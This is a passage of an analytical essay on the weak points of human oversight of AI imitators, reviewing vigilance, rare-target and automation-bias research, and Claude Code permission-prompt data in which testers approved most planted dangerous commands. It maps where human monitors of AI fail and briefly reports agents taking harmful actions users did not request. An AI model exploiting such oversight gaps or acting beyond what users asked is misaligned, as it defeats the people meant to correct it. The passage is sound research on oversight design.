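To test this, Thomson and colleagues had people look for the names of four-legged creatures in a stream of words. One group also saw names of creatures without four legs, which tempted them into false alarms. When the researchers compared only the targets with these lures, the loss of sensitivity disappeared but the reluctance remained. Klein and Feltmate accept that many measured declines could be artefacts, but they think it would be wrong to conclude that sensitivity never falls. In one of their own experiments, a sensitivity index on which 1 is perfect fell only from 0.905 to 0.886. They also take seriously the possibility of lapses, when the observer isn't attending at all. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decrement one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology but list its cause among the field's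 central open problems.

The remedy depends on the cause, because a reluctant watcher may respond to better incentives, but one whose mind has wandered needs an interruption. Either way, she misses the errors of an imitator that has silently gone wrong. Her task is also harder than Mackworth's test, because people detect fewer signals when signals are rarer. His participants had a signal every two minutes or so, while a mature imitator might make one serious mistake a month.

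In one of Mackworth's conditions, participants monitored the clock while expecting instructions by telephone. The only call came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Expecting the call lowered their detection overall, but receiving it raised detection sharply. The encouragement probably did not cause the improvement, because Klein and Feltmate report that urging people to be attentive had no effect, whereas a striking interruption did. If the result carries over, a demonstrator who does other work between queries will do that work slightly worse. The experiment did not measure how well participants could answer a difficult question by telephone.

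### Rare dangers among the queries

In a watching experiment, participants can't go back to a signal they missed. A query stays on the screen until the demonstrator answers it, so medical and baggage screening are closer comparisons. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the image in these tasks remains until the viewer moves on. People still miss rare things under these conditions.

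Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task and varied the share of images that contained a target. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* reports that when that share fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, detection fell from about 93 per cent to 70 per cent. Misses therefore became about four times as common. Habit may be part of the reason, because observers who repeatedly answer "absent" can start to give that answer too quickly, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

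Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested whether experts make the same mistake in their normal work, and reported the results in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the regular workload of 14 hospital radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience. This raised the share of cancers in the radiologists' daily work only from about 0.3 to 1 per cent, and none of them reported noticing the additions. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session of about three hours.

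| | Clinic, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. By the formula above, d′ was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. The radiologists may therefore have been somewhat better at the task in the laboratory, as well as more willing to call a case suspicious, although with only 50 cancers the difference in d′ could be due to chance.

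The experiment could not isolate rarity completely, because the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study and that no patient depended on it. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the radiologists less careful in the laboratory. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, by contrast, found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because its task was easy.

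These experiments suggest that how well a person on call for an imitator notices problems depends on the share of her queries that contain one, which need not rise or fall with the query rate. Suppose one refund request in 1,000 is fraudulent. If the imitator's models disagree mainly about suspicious requests, perhaps half of the clerk's queries are frauds, and she may catch more of them than if she handled all 1,000 requests herself. If the models disagree mainly about harmless details, she may see one fraud in 5,000 queries and miss it. In both cases her answers depend on which requests the imitator handles without her, which violates fairness.

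In Christiano's worst case, where only one of N queries prevents a catastrophe, a demonstrator who sees a recommendation before choosing is searching for a single bad proposal in a long run of mostly harmless ones. If she chooses without seeing recommendations, she has nothing to detect.

A steady supply of problem cases may not prepare the person on call for every kind of problem. Researchers analysed about 200 million trials from Airport Scanner, a mobile game in which players search luggage for forbidden items. Mitroff, one of the researchers, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* that players seemed to adjust to the frequency of each item separately and give little priority to those that hardly ever appeared. A clerk who sees forged receipts every day might still overlook a type of fraud that comes up once a year.

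### From the first reaction to a usable answer

A demonstrator can react to a tone long before she can give a sensible answer. Response time includes both the time she takes to react and the time she then needs to work out an answer, and these depend on different things.

First reactions get slower during a long watch. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which people took longer to respond to signals as a 40- to 50-minute session went on, then sped up after an interruption. Sleep loss also slows reactions. In the psychomotor vigilance task, a person presses a key as soon as a timer appears, and researchers usually count any response slower than half a second as a lapse. Losing about four hours' sleep has a moderate to large effect on performance, even in a three-minute test. But these delays are short, and the travel agent would not lose a client by taking an extra second to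 pick up the telephone.

Understanding the situation takes longer. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people perform a navigation task with an expert system that later failed. Participants who understood the situation poorly took longer to decide what to do after the failure. How much control participants had during normal operation strongly affected how well they understood the situation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing, because people keep track of a situation better when they make the decisions themselves than when they receive them.

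Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, divide the out-of-the-loop problem into detecting that a system has failed and working out what state it is in. A query solves only the detection part. The slides also list the crash of an Airbus A320 at Strasbourg in 1992, in which the crew may have confused two modes of the autopilot and set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute instead of 3.3 degrees. A demonstrator who has not followed the imitator's last hundred actions could quickly and confidently misread a query in the same way.

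How long it takes to catch up depends on the work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) notes that operators who controlled a process plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. This is an observation about good practice, not a measured minimum, but it shows how much time a person can need after first reacting before they can give a usable answer.

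If each query needs that sort of preparation, a low query rate saves much less time than it seems to. Suppose each of the travel agency's roughly 12,300 client decisions takes one minute, and each of its 487 queries needs another 15 minutes of catching up. The queries then take about 130 hours, compared with 205 hours for handling every decision without a break. The agent makes 4 per cent of the decisions but spends 63 per cent of the time that making all of them would take. The real share of time would be lower, because choosing a restaurant needs far less background than running a chemical plant and queries that come close together can share the preparation, but it would still be above 4 per cent wherever the demonstrator needs context.

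Some situations leave no time to catch up. Bainbridge advises that failures which develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that the plant should not be built if such a response is impossible and failure would be unacceptable. With slower failures, an operator can gain time through emergency actions practised until they are automatic. An imitator would similarly need a safe holding action for every situation in which it might query someone. Endsley and Kiris tested people who were already working on the task, whereas a demonstrator whom the imitator wakes at three in the morning would have to catch up on the situation while half asleep.

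### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's paper also contains the best-known argument that partial automation undermines the person it relies on. Bainbridge argues that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is usually monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires practised skills, knowledge that comes to mind quickly, and an up-to-date picture of the plant, all of which people acquire by running it. The operator loses these once the machine runs the plant, but she still has to take over when something has gone wrong and the work is harder than usual. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

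By Bainbridge's reasoning, as the imitator's queries become rarer, the demonstrator will be less prepared for each one, including the late ones that may matter most.

The experiments support some steps of her argument better than others. Citing Mackworth, she writes that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention on a quiet display for more than about half an hour, and that monitoring for unlikely faults is therefore "humanly impossible". This goes beyond the data, since detection in the clock test fell by only about a tenth in that time. Her conclusion that an automatic alarm should do the monitoring is still sensible. So is her next question of who will notice if the alarm itself stops working, as happens when an imitator loses the correct model.

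Endsley and Kiris's results support the step about the up-to-date picture. Bainbridge's paper gives weaker support for the step about skills. It cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshot and had to correct. These studies show that experience helps, but long-run studies are needed to show how quickly people lose their skills.

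One of Bainbridge's points applies less to an imitator. She says that monitoring a computer is an impossible task for a person when the computer is there because it decides better than people do, since the person has no standard by which to overrule it. An imitator is judged by the demonstrator's own judgement, so in principle the demonstrator can always tell whether it acted as they would have. This requires the imitator to work slowly enough for the demonstrator to follow, as Bainbridge says any computer must if a person has to check its decisions.

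### Objections to the laboratory evidence

Laboratory tasks are dull, and people sometimes do well on them without doing what the experimenter intended. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* describes Brian Shackel, a psychologist who took the clock test in 1952 during several nights without sleep. His scores never got worse. Years later he explained that he had been pacing the room and counting the clicks. He had noticed that the pointer was one space too far along after 25 clicks, and the test allowed 15 seconds for a response. A good score on this test therefore doesn't prove that someone was paying attention.

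More interesting work may also reduce the decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments by Adams and colleagues in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they still missed many signals. When Jerison had people monitor three displays at once, the decline began with the first signal. Complexity can therefore remove the decrement or make it worse, and it did not make people reliable in either case.

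Many participants also had little training. Teichner complained of this in 1972 and cited two studies in which practice considerably reduced missed signals. In an experiment by Fisk and Schneider, people practised a detection task over several hundred trials until it became automatic, and their performance then stayed steady throughout the session. A demonstrator is an expert by definition, so she may keep handling routine cases well. But the imitator soon learns those cases and stops calling her for them. The remaining cases are unfamiliar to her too, and the mammography results show that years of experience do not remove the difficulty of detecting rare targets.

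Low stakes don't entirely explain the results either. The research began with aircrews whose failures let submarines through to attack Allied ships, and the radiologists missed more cancers when they believed the patients were real than they did in the laboratory. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards did improve the detection of rare targets, but that frequency had more influence than reward when the two favoured different targets.

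A more serious limitation is that these tasks require people to detect a target, and their answers can be checked. A pointer either skips or it doesn't, and a biopsy can settle whether a tumour was present. A sales representative deciding how to reply to an angry client has to judge what to say, and she could be fully alert and still choose badly. The experiments give good reason to expect lapses from a rarely called demonstrator, but they don't provide an error rate for work like hers.

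### What helped in trials

Breaks are the best-supported remedy for the vigilance decrement. In Mackworth's test, a half-hour rest restored performance completely. Klein and Feltmate describe a later experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced both missed signals and the slowing of responses. Telling people how they were doing also helped. An employer who wants continuous watching could therefore alternate two people in half-hour shifts, which would double the labour. This would do little for a person who is only waiting, because her main problem is lost context, which a break doesn't restore.

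Helping people find rare targets has been harder. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only change that raised detection was adding occasional bursts in which targets were frequent and participants learned whether each answer was right. The bursts also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen every case.

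Occasional random queries would reveal a change in the demonstrator, but they may not keep her alert, because they are usually routine cases and so lower the share of problems among the cases she sees. They also have no known right answer, so the imitator can't give her feedback. To copy the method that worked, designers would have to write difficult cases with known answers and present them in batches. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely insert known cases to check quality, but even their single study required fictitious patients, matching records and a block on official reports.

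Practice cases can cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. Bainbridge notes that simulators cannot reproduce unknown faults, and recommends training in general strategies instead. She also warns against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

Her own first suggestion is to let the operator run the process by hand for a short period in every shift. For an imitator, this would mean giving the demonstrator a block of consecutive decisions, whether or not the models disagree. The demonstrator would have to catch up only once per block and would see normal cases in context. Twenty minutes of an eight-hour shift is about 4 per cent of the decisions, which would roughly double the demonstrator's share in the travel agency simulation.

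## Experiments on people who approve a machine's suggestions

In Cohen and colleagues' scheme, the demonstrator answers a query by choosing an action herself. Most products that consult a person propose an action for that person to approve or refuse.

Inattentive people make different mistakes when they approve a suggestion than when they choose an answer themselves. A travel agent who has to name a restaurant must at least find out who the client is, and any careless mistake is her own. If a suggested restaurant is already on the screen, she can approve it without reading anything and let through any mistake the machine made.

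Chiodo and colleagues use a route planner to distinguish these roles. The planner might offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or involve the driver throughout, starting with where and when to travel. They call the first role "trivial monitoring" and argue that it may be especially prone to fatigue, lack of courage to stop the process, and automation bias, which is the tendency to go along with the machine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, says researchers first described this bias in aviation. Chiodo and colleagues did not measure the differences between the roles, but researchers have now measured people in the first one.

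### Permission prompts in a coding agent

Claude Code is a coding agent that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user's permission before it acts. Users approve 97 per cent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Anthropic takes the 97 per cent approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. The rate alone doesn't prove this, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of commands if 97 per cent were harmless. Other figures from the same source make Anthropic's interpretation more likely. When Claude Code asks users to approve a plan instead of a single command, they reject it 39 per cent of the time. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive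 sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic also tested directly whether people notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study, and they worked in an environment built for it. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, since only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

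They refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's classifier, a program that checks each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
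| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Putting the testers behind the classifier as a second check would therefore have stopped only six more commands. The testers approved 86 per cent of the dangerous commands, close to the 90 per cent assumed in the earlier arithmetic on rubber-stamping. Early in a session they refused about 17 per cent of the planted commands, but after 50 or more prompts they refused only about 5 per cent.

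Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making automatic approval the default, so it had an interest in what they showed. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and may have assumed that a research vendor would not let them do real damage. Each of them saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start. The results count hits but not false alarms, so readers can't calculate the testers' sensitivity or tell whether they misjudged the command or never looked at it. The testers also answered prompts in quick succession. An imitator might query its demonstrator that often in its first days, but the test didn't measure how a specialist would handle two queries a week.

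Anthropic's data come from real use, so they avoid the problem of the artificial setting. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with automatic approval. The comparison is limited because an AI model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work.

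Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who has long warned about the security of coding agents, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that its automatic mode resists malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the test with planted commands either.

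Independent surveys support the general picture. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or connected tools.

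Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved some kind of action without close review, against 67 per cent of the others, a gap that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to do this than those who did not (70 per cent against 43). The 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could physically harm someone were also more likely to do it than other respondents, for six of the seven kinds of action. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and the survey can't show what caused these differences. But it doesn't support the hope that a demonstrator who knows the stakes will read every prompt.

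Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, said they stopped reading because of time pressure, fatigue and too much information. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with AI agents and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files, so even an attentive user could not have made an informed choice.

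Some users who stop checking each prompt have evidently moved their attention to the work itself. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users switched on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. An imitator's operator could not count on that attention, because a demonstrator on call is not supposed to have to watch the work.

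### Experts and wrong suggestions

Permission prompts interrupt people who want to get on with something else. In medical studies, judging the case is the whole job.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories for how suspicious an image is. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

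| Experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Readers saw a suggestion on the screen in both columns of the table, so the gap between the columns includes the help from right suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones. A reader who accepted every suggestion would have rated 28 of the 40 mammograms correctly, or 70 per cent. Weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions, the overall scores were about 62 per cent for the inexperienced group, 64 for the middle group and 71 for the very experienced. So the readers' own judgement made two of the three groups less accurate than the suggestions alone, and added only about one percentage point in the third.

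*Augmentation or erosion?* calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias among the studies it covers, but cautions against applying the percentages to practice because the system was simulated. The simulated system was wrong on three suggestions in ten. An imitator with that error rate would be in an early stage of learning or facing unusually hard cases. But the imitator queries its demonstrator only on hard cases, so the error rate is more realistic for a demonstrator than for a hospital.

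A smaller study from 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, has the baseline that the mammography abstract lacks. Nine readers judged 20 brain scans twice, once with AI markings and once without. When the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23 per cent of readings with the markings, compared with 63 per cent without them. The share fell from 60 to 47 per cent among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 per cent among very experienced ones. Each group's figure is based on only 30 readings, so a modest effect on the experts remains possible.

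Experience protects people to some degree, though the two studies differ on how much. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that the setting also matters. Of the studies it collected, nine found automation bias and four did not. All four that found none used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Another three of the nine used experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias.

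The figures for testers and online workers probably overstate how often a demonstrator would approve a bad suggestion in her first months, because she is an expert doing her own work. That is good for the design, but the mammography results are harder to discount, since reading mammograms is what radiologists do. Even the most experienced group of radiologists misread more than half of the wrongly labelled images.

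### Better machines and lazier people

An imitator's suggestions improve as it learns, but Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that better suggestions can make the person perform worse. In his model, a person can either make the effort to be sure of the right answer or save the effort and follow the machine. As the machine improves, the person has reason to follow it more often, including in some cases where it is wrong. Accuracy is therefore perfect when the machine is useless, because the person does all the work, and when the machine never errs, but it is lower in between.

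To test this, he hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual rates. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international skills survey that had measured each person's mathematical ability, so every decision had a known right answer. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the time, or always, and they knew which accuracy to expect. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, and only the other 32 counted.

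| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's recommendation | – | 53% | 74% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Time per application | 20 s | 30 s | 19 s |

The difference in effort is clear, but the difference in accuracy is much less certain. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with no AI, while those with the better AI worked at about the normal speed. The weaker AI's one-point advantage in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The advantage approached conventional significance only on a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence (p = 0.05 and 0.06).

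The share of recommendations followed is also an imperfect measure of deference, because two judges often agree independently. A recruiter who was right 72.3 per cent of the time and ignored both AIs would still agree with the better one on about 66 per cent of applications and the weaker one on 61 per cent, if her errors were unrelated to theirs. Recruiters with the better AI agreed with it only somewhat more often than if they had never looked at it, and those with the weaker AI seem to have actively resisted it.

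Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The two descriptions of the AI differed in several phrases besides the percentage, such as "very well" instead of "well", so it is unclear which difference changed the recruiters' behaviour. He also points out that the better AI would have been right 85 per cent of the time on its own, compared with 74 per cent after the recruiters intervened. He concludes that people should not be doing simple prediction tasks like this one.

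That advice fits recruiting by test score better than it fits an imitator. The recruiters' AI had learned from measured ability, so it could be right where they were wrong. An imitator's only standard is its demonstrator's judgement, and there is no standard left if she defers to the imitator.

### What people miss when they check

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which shows what kinds of mistakes get past a reviewer. In it, 2,784 online workers checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports, though the researchers had written the figures themselves. Each worker saw ten tables, and the last seven counted towards the results. The figures for four of those seven were wrong, so a worker who accepted everything would have scored 43 per cent. On average the workers scored about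 67 per cent.

The workers caught 82 per cent of spelling errors, such as two digits swapped, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught 31 per cent of the errors that required applying the definitions in the instructions. Inattention can't explain all of the missed errors, because the workers spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), and about as long on their incorrect answers as on their correct ones. Many of them probably checked the suggestions but didn't know enough to judge them. A demonstrator knows her subject, which should help her catch errors that depend on definitions. But the timings also show that review time is a poor measure of review quality, so an operator couldn't detect rubber-stamping just by timing the answers.

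When a task has no single right answer, a machine's suggestion can change people's answers without causing an identifiable mistake. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied tasks in which several labels could be reasonable. They collected more than 7,000 labels from 410 people, some of whom saw a language model's suggestion first. Those who saw suggestions were more confident but no faster, and they adopted the suggestions so often that the distribution of labels changed significantly. Language models scored higher when the researchers graded them against these labels.

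This is the closest experimental parallel to an imitator that learns from approvals. The sales representative's replies to clients are also judgements with several acceptable answers. If the screen shows her a draft and she accepts it, the imitator will look more accurate to its operator than it is.

### Answers that come from a chatbot

Leaving the screen blank removes the product's own suggestion, but the demonstrator may get one elsewhere, as some people paid to label data or fill in surveys already do. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two online platforms and looked for signs that respondents had used a language model. Its detection rules flagged 8 per cent of 50 respondents on Prolific and 83.7 per cent of 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Both groups were in the United States and had approval ratings above 98 per cent.

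Both samples are small, and a flag does not prove that a respondent used a chatbot. On Mechanical Turk, 41 per cent of the respondents also came from closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together, or one person may have answered several times. However, the gap between the platforms is too large to be chance, so no single rate of chatbot use applies to all paid respondents.

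Wu and colleagues had the same problem with their survey of developers. In five of the 583 submissions, the respondents identified themselves as bots or language models. The researchers later threw out another submission that gave identical ratings in five blocks of questions and contained an answer beginning "A strong survey response would be:".

None of these people was a skilled employee answering questions about her own clients. A travel agent with a reputation to protect has less reason to outsource her opinion than a stranger earning a few dollars. Still, a query that arrives at the end of a long day and needs 15 minutes of reading is the sort of work people hand to a chatbot. The imitator would record the chatbot's answer as the demonstrator's and learn to copy it. If the chatbot and the imitator run on the same underlying language model, the imitator is in effect learning from its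 own output. The algorithm can't detect this, because it observes only the answer.

Designers could ban chatbots or watch how the demonstrator works, but monitoring adds to the cost of keeping her on call. Detecting chatbot text will also get harder as it improves. Wu and colleagues used language model classifications and automatic checks to pick out 38 suspicious responses, which team members then examined by hand. They excluded nobody based on a language model's classification alone.

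### What the remedies cost

The obvious way to guard against automation bias is to collect the person's answer before showing her the machine's. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* used this order with trainee radiologists, who read each mammogram on their own and then reassessed it with the AI output. When they changed their category, their reasons were split about equally among three types: the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked, they trusted it more than their own first judgement, or the reason was something else or unclear. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. The reassessment therefore led to both corrections and deference to the AI.

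The demonstrator's first answer is the valuable one for an imitator. The software could record it as evidence about her before showing her any suggestion, and then let her revise the action she takes. That suggestion could not influence her first answer, though habits formed by seeing hundreds of earlier ones might. She might also put less work into her first answer if she knows a second opinion is coming.

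How much time a person spends by answering before she sees the machine's suggestion depends on what she has to produce. Suggestions saved Schroeder and colleagues' annotators no time, and the better AI saved Dell'Acqua's recruiters about a second and a half per application, an amount he could not distinguish from zero. For short judgements like these, answering first adds only the time it takes to look again once the suggestion appears, and leaving out the suggestion adds none. When the answer is a contract or a computer program, writing one's own version first uses up nearly all the time that the suggestion was meant to save.

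Another remedy is to plant suggestions known to be wrong, either to test a person or to keep her alert. The evidence that this keeps people alert is mixed, and it probably doesn't unless they are told which suggestions were wrong. In the baggage-screening experiments, bursts of frequent targets helped when people learned whether each answer was right. Beck and colleagues gave half of their participants three wrong suggestions at the start, without feedback, and these participants were no better at catching later errors than those who had started with three correct ones.

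Dell'Acqua's weaker AI amounts to an extreme version of the same remedy, since one in four of its suggestions was wrong. It kept recruiters working, but they took about 50% longer. Their accuracy may have improved by one decision in a hundred, or not at all. Ten extra seconds on each of the travel agent's 487 queries would add up to 81 minutes. If each query took 15 minutes and the extra time grew in proportion to the task, the total would be about 61 extra hours.

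Planting bad suggestions is a more dependable way to measure how many a demonstrator catches, but it needs a fair number of cases. If she catches 80 per cent of bad suggestions, fifty planted cases would give an estimate within about 11 percentage points of that rate. Checking them would take her 25 minutes at 30 seconds each, or twelve and a half hours at 15 minutes each. The estimate would also go out of date if her attention changed.

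Designers can also ask users fewer, larger questions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. According to the paper, plans and previews of file changes give the user the most information, but most prompts in current products show only a one-line command. Reviewing fifty prompts carefully, at 30 seconds each, would take 25 minutes, so a user could study one plan for ten minutes and still save time.

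The main evidence that people look harder at plans is that Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of them. Those users could be reading carefully, but they may also have changed their minds about what they want. Anthropic has reported no test with planted errors in plans. Approving a plan also leaves its individual steps unexamined, and a sensible plan can still lead to a destructive command. Developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues mostly interrupted their agents for reasons that a plan might reveal, such as a misunderstood task (65 per cent) or an unsuitable approach (54 per cent). Only 34 per cent named a risky or destructive command. Once a demonstrator has approved ten steps together, an imitator also can no longer query her when its models disagree about the seventh.

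Smaller changes to the screen may help a little. Half of Beck and colleagues' participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, and this extra work made them reject fewer suggestions. Their overall accuracy did not suffer (it was 68 per cent, against 66 for the others) because they also rejected fewer correct ones. Where a missed error does far more harm than a needless correction, that would be a bad trade, so rejecting a suggestion should take no more effort than accepting it. In the developer survey, those who inspected line-by-line displays of changes were less likely to approve several sensitive kinds of action without a close look, although they may just have been more careful people.

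Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a £0.75 bonus on top of a £1.95 fee if they were among the most accurate tenth, but the bonus did not change accuracy. It was small and most workers had no chance of winning it, so a better-designed reward might do more. The workers' attitude to AI, surveyed a week earlier, was the best predictor of performance. Sceptics caught more of the errors but also rejected more of the correct suggestions, and an operator who hired them as demonstrators would pay for the extra time they spent on those.

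## Long-run studies of how human judgement and skill change

Most of the experiments on attention and approval lasted minutes or hours, but a demonstrator may be on call for years. Over that time, the answer to the same query can change for at least four reasons. The demonstrator may be inconsistent from day to day, she may have changed her mind, she may have lost skill because the imitator now does most of the work, or she may have left and been replaced.

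Suppose the travel agency's demonstrator rejects a restaurant for a client, then accepts it for the same client a year later. The imitator should follow the change if she has learned something about the client, and resist it if she has forgotten how to read a menu critically. If she could have given either answer on either day, her judgement hasn't changed, and the imitator would ideally act on her usual judgement instead of copying her wavering. If a new employee gave the second answer, the right response depends on whether the agency hired her to use her own judgement or to continue her predecessor's, which only the agency can decide.

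The imitator has no access to these reasons because the models Cohen and colleagues give it only predict the next action. It can't distinguish an agent who has grown wiser from one who has grown careless if both would make the same choices. To tell them apart, the designers would need information outside the record, such as whether the client enjoyed the meal.

### The same person asked twice

Researchers who build language software pay annotators to label text. They usually check whether annotators agree with each other, but rarely whether the same annotator gives the same text the same label twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers in the field and found only 56 relevant ones that reported this self-agreement.

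They then ran their own test. Online workers labelled fifty items for each of four tasks and repeated the work two weeks later. Of the thirty people who started, sixteen completed everything.

| Task | Agreed with themselves | Agreed with another person |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.6% | 58.6% |
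| Does an expression refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| Overall | 74.2% | 66.7% |

People therefore changed about a quarter of their answers. A few careless workers can't explain this, because even the most consistent person changed 18.5 per cent. But Abercrombie and colleagues chose items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so the figures overstate inconsistency on ordinary cases. The figures may be a better guide to the questions an imitator asks a person, because it also selects those for difficulty, although models can disagree about a case that a person finds easy.

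A worker's answer can change because they responded unusually on either occasion. If each worker had a usual answer to every item in the two-label offensiveness task and departed from it at random, a departure rate of about 15 per cent would produce the observed number of changes. A faithful imitator would copy those departures too. They also weaken the strongest part of the safety result, which concerns actions the demonstrator would never take, because someone who might give either answer to a borderline case rules out neither.

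Other studies have found far more consistent judgements. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one expert marked up the grammar of medieval Latin documents, which repeat many phrases. When the same or nearly the same words came up weeks or months later, the expert made the same choice 99.3 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the type of decision. The paper calls this an upper bound, because it is easiest to be consistent on repeated phrases. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated pairs of texts on a five-point scale and saw some pairs again after a long delay, in reverse order. Their ratings changed by 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. The paper calls this high stability, though an average change of 0.33 is equivalent to a third of the ratings moving by one point.

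People seem to become less consistent with their own earlier judgements as the interval grows. Abercrombie and colleagues cite one study in which consistency fell steadily over intervals of a week, two weeks and a month, and another that found a similar decline between a few minutes and a few days. Comparisons between different people are harder to interpret. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators agreed almost perfectly on tweets they had labelled within a minute of each other, and much less when their labels were more than a day apart. But the long gaps came mostly in later batches, when the annotators were also under academic pressure, so time may not be the only cause.

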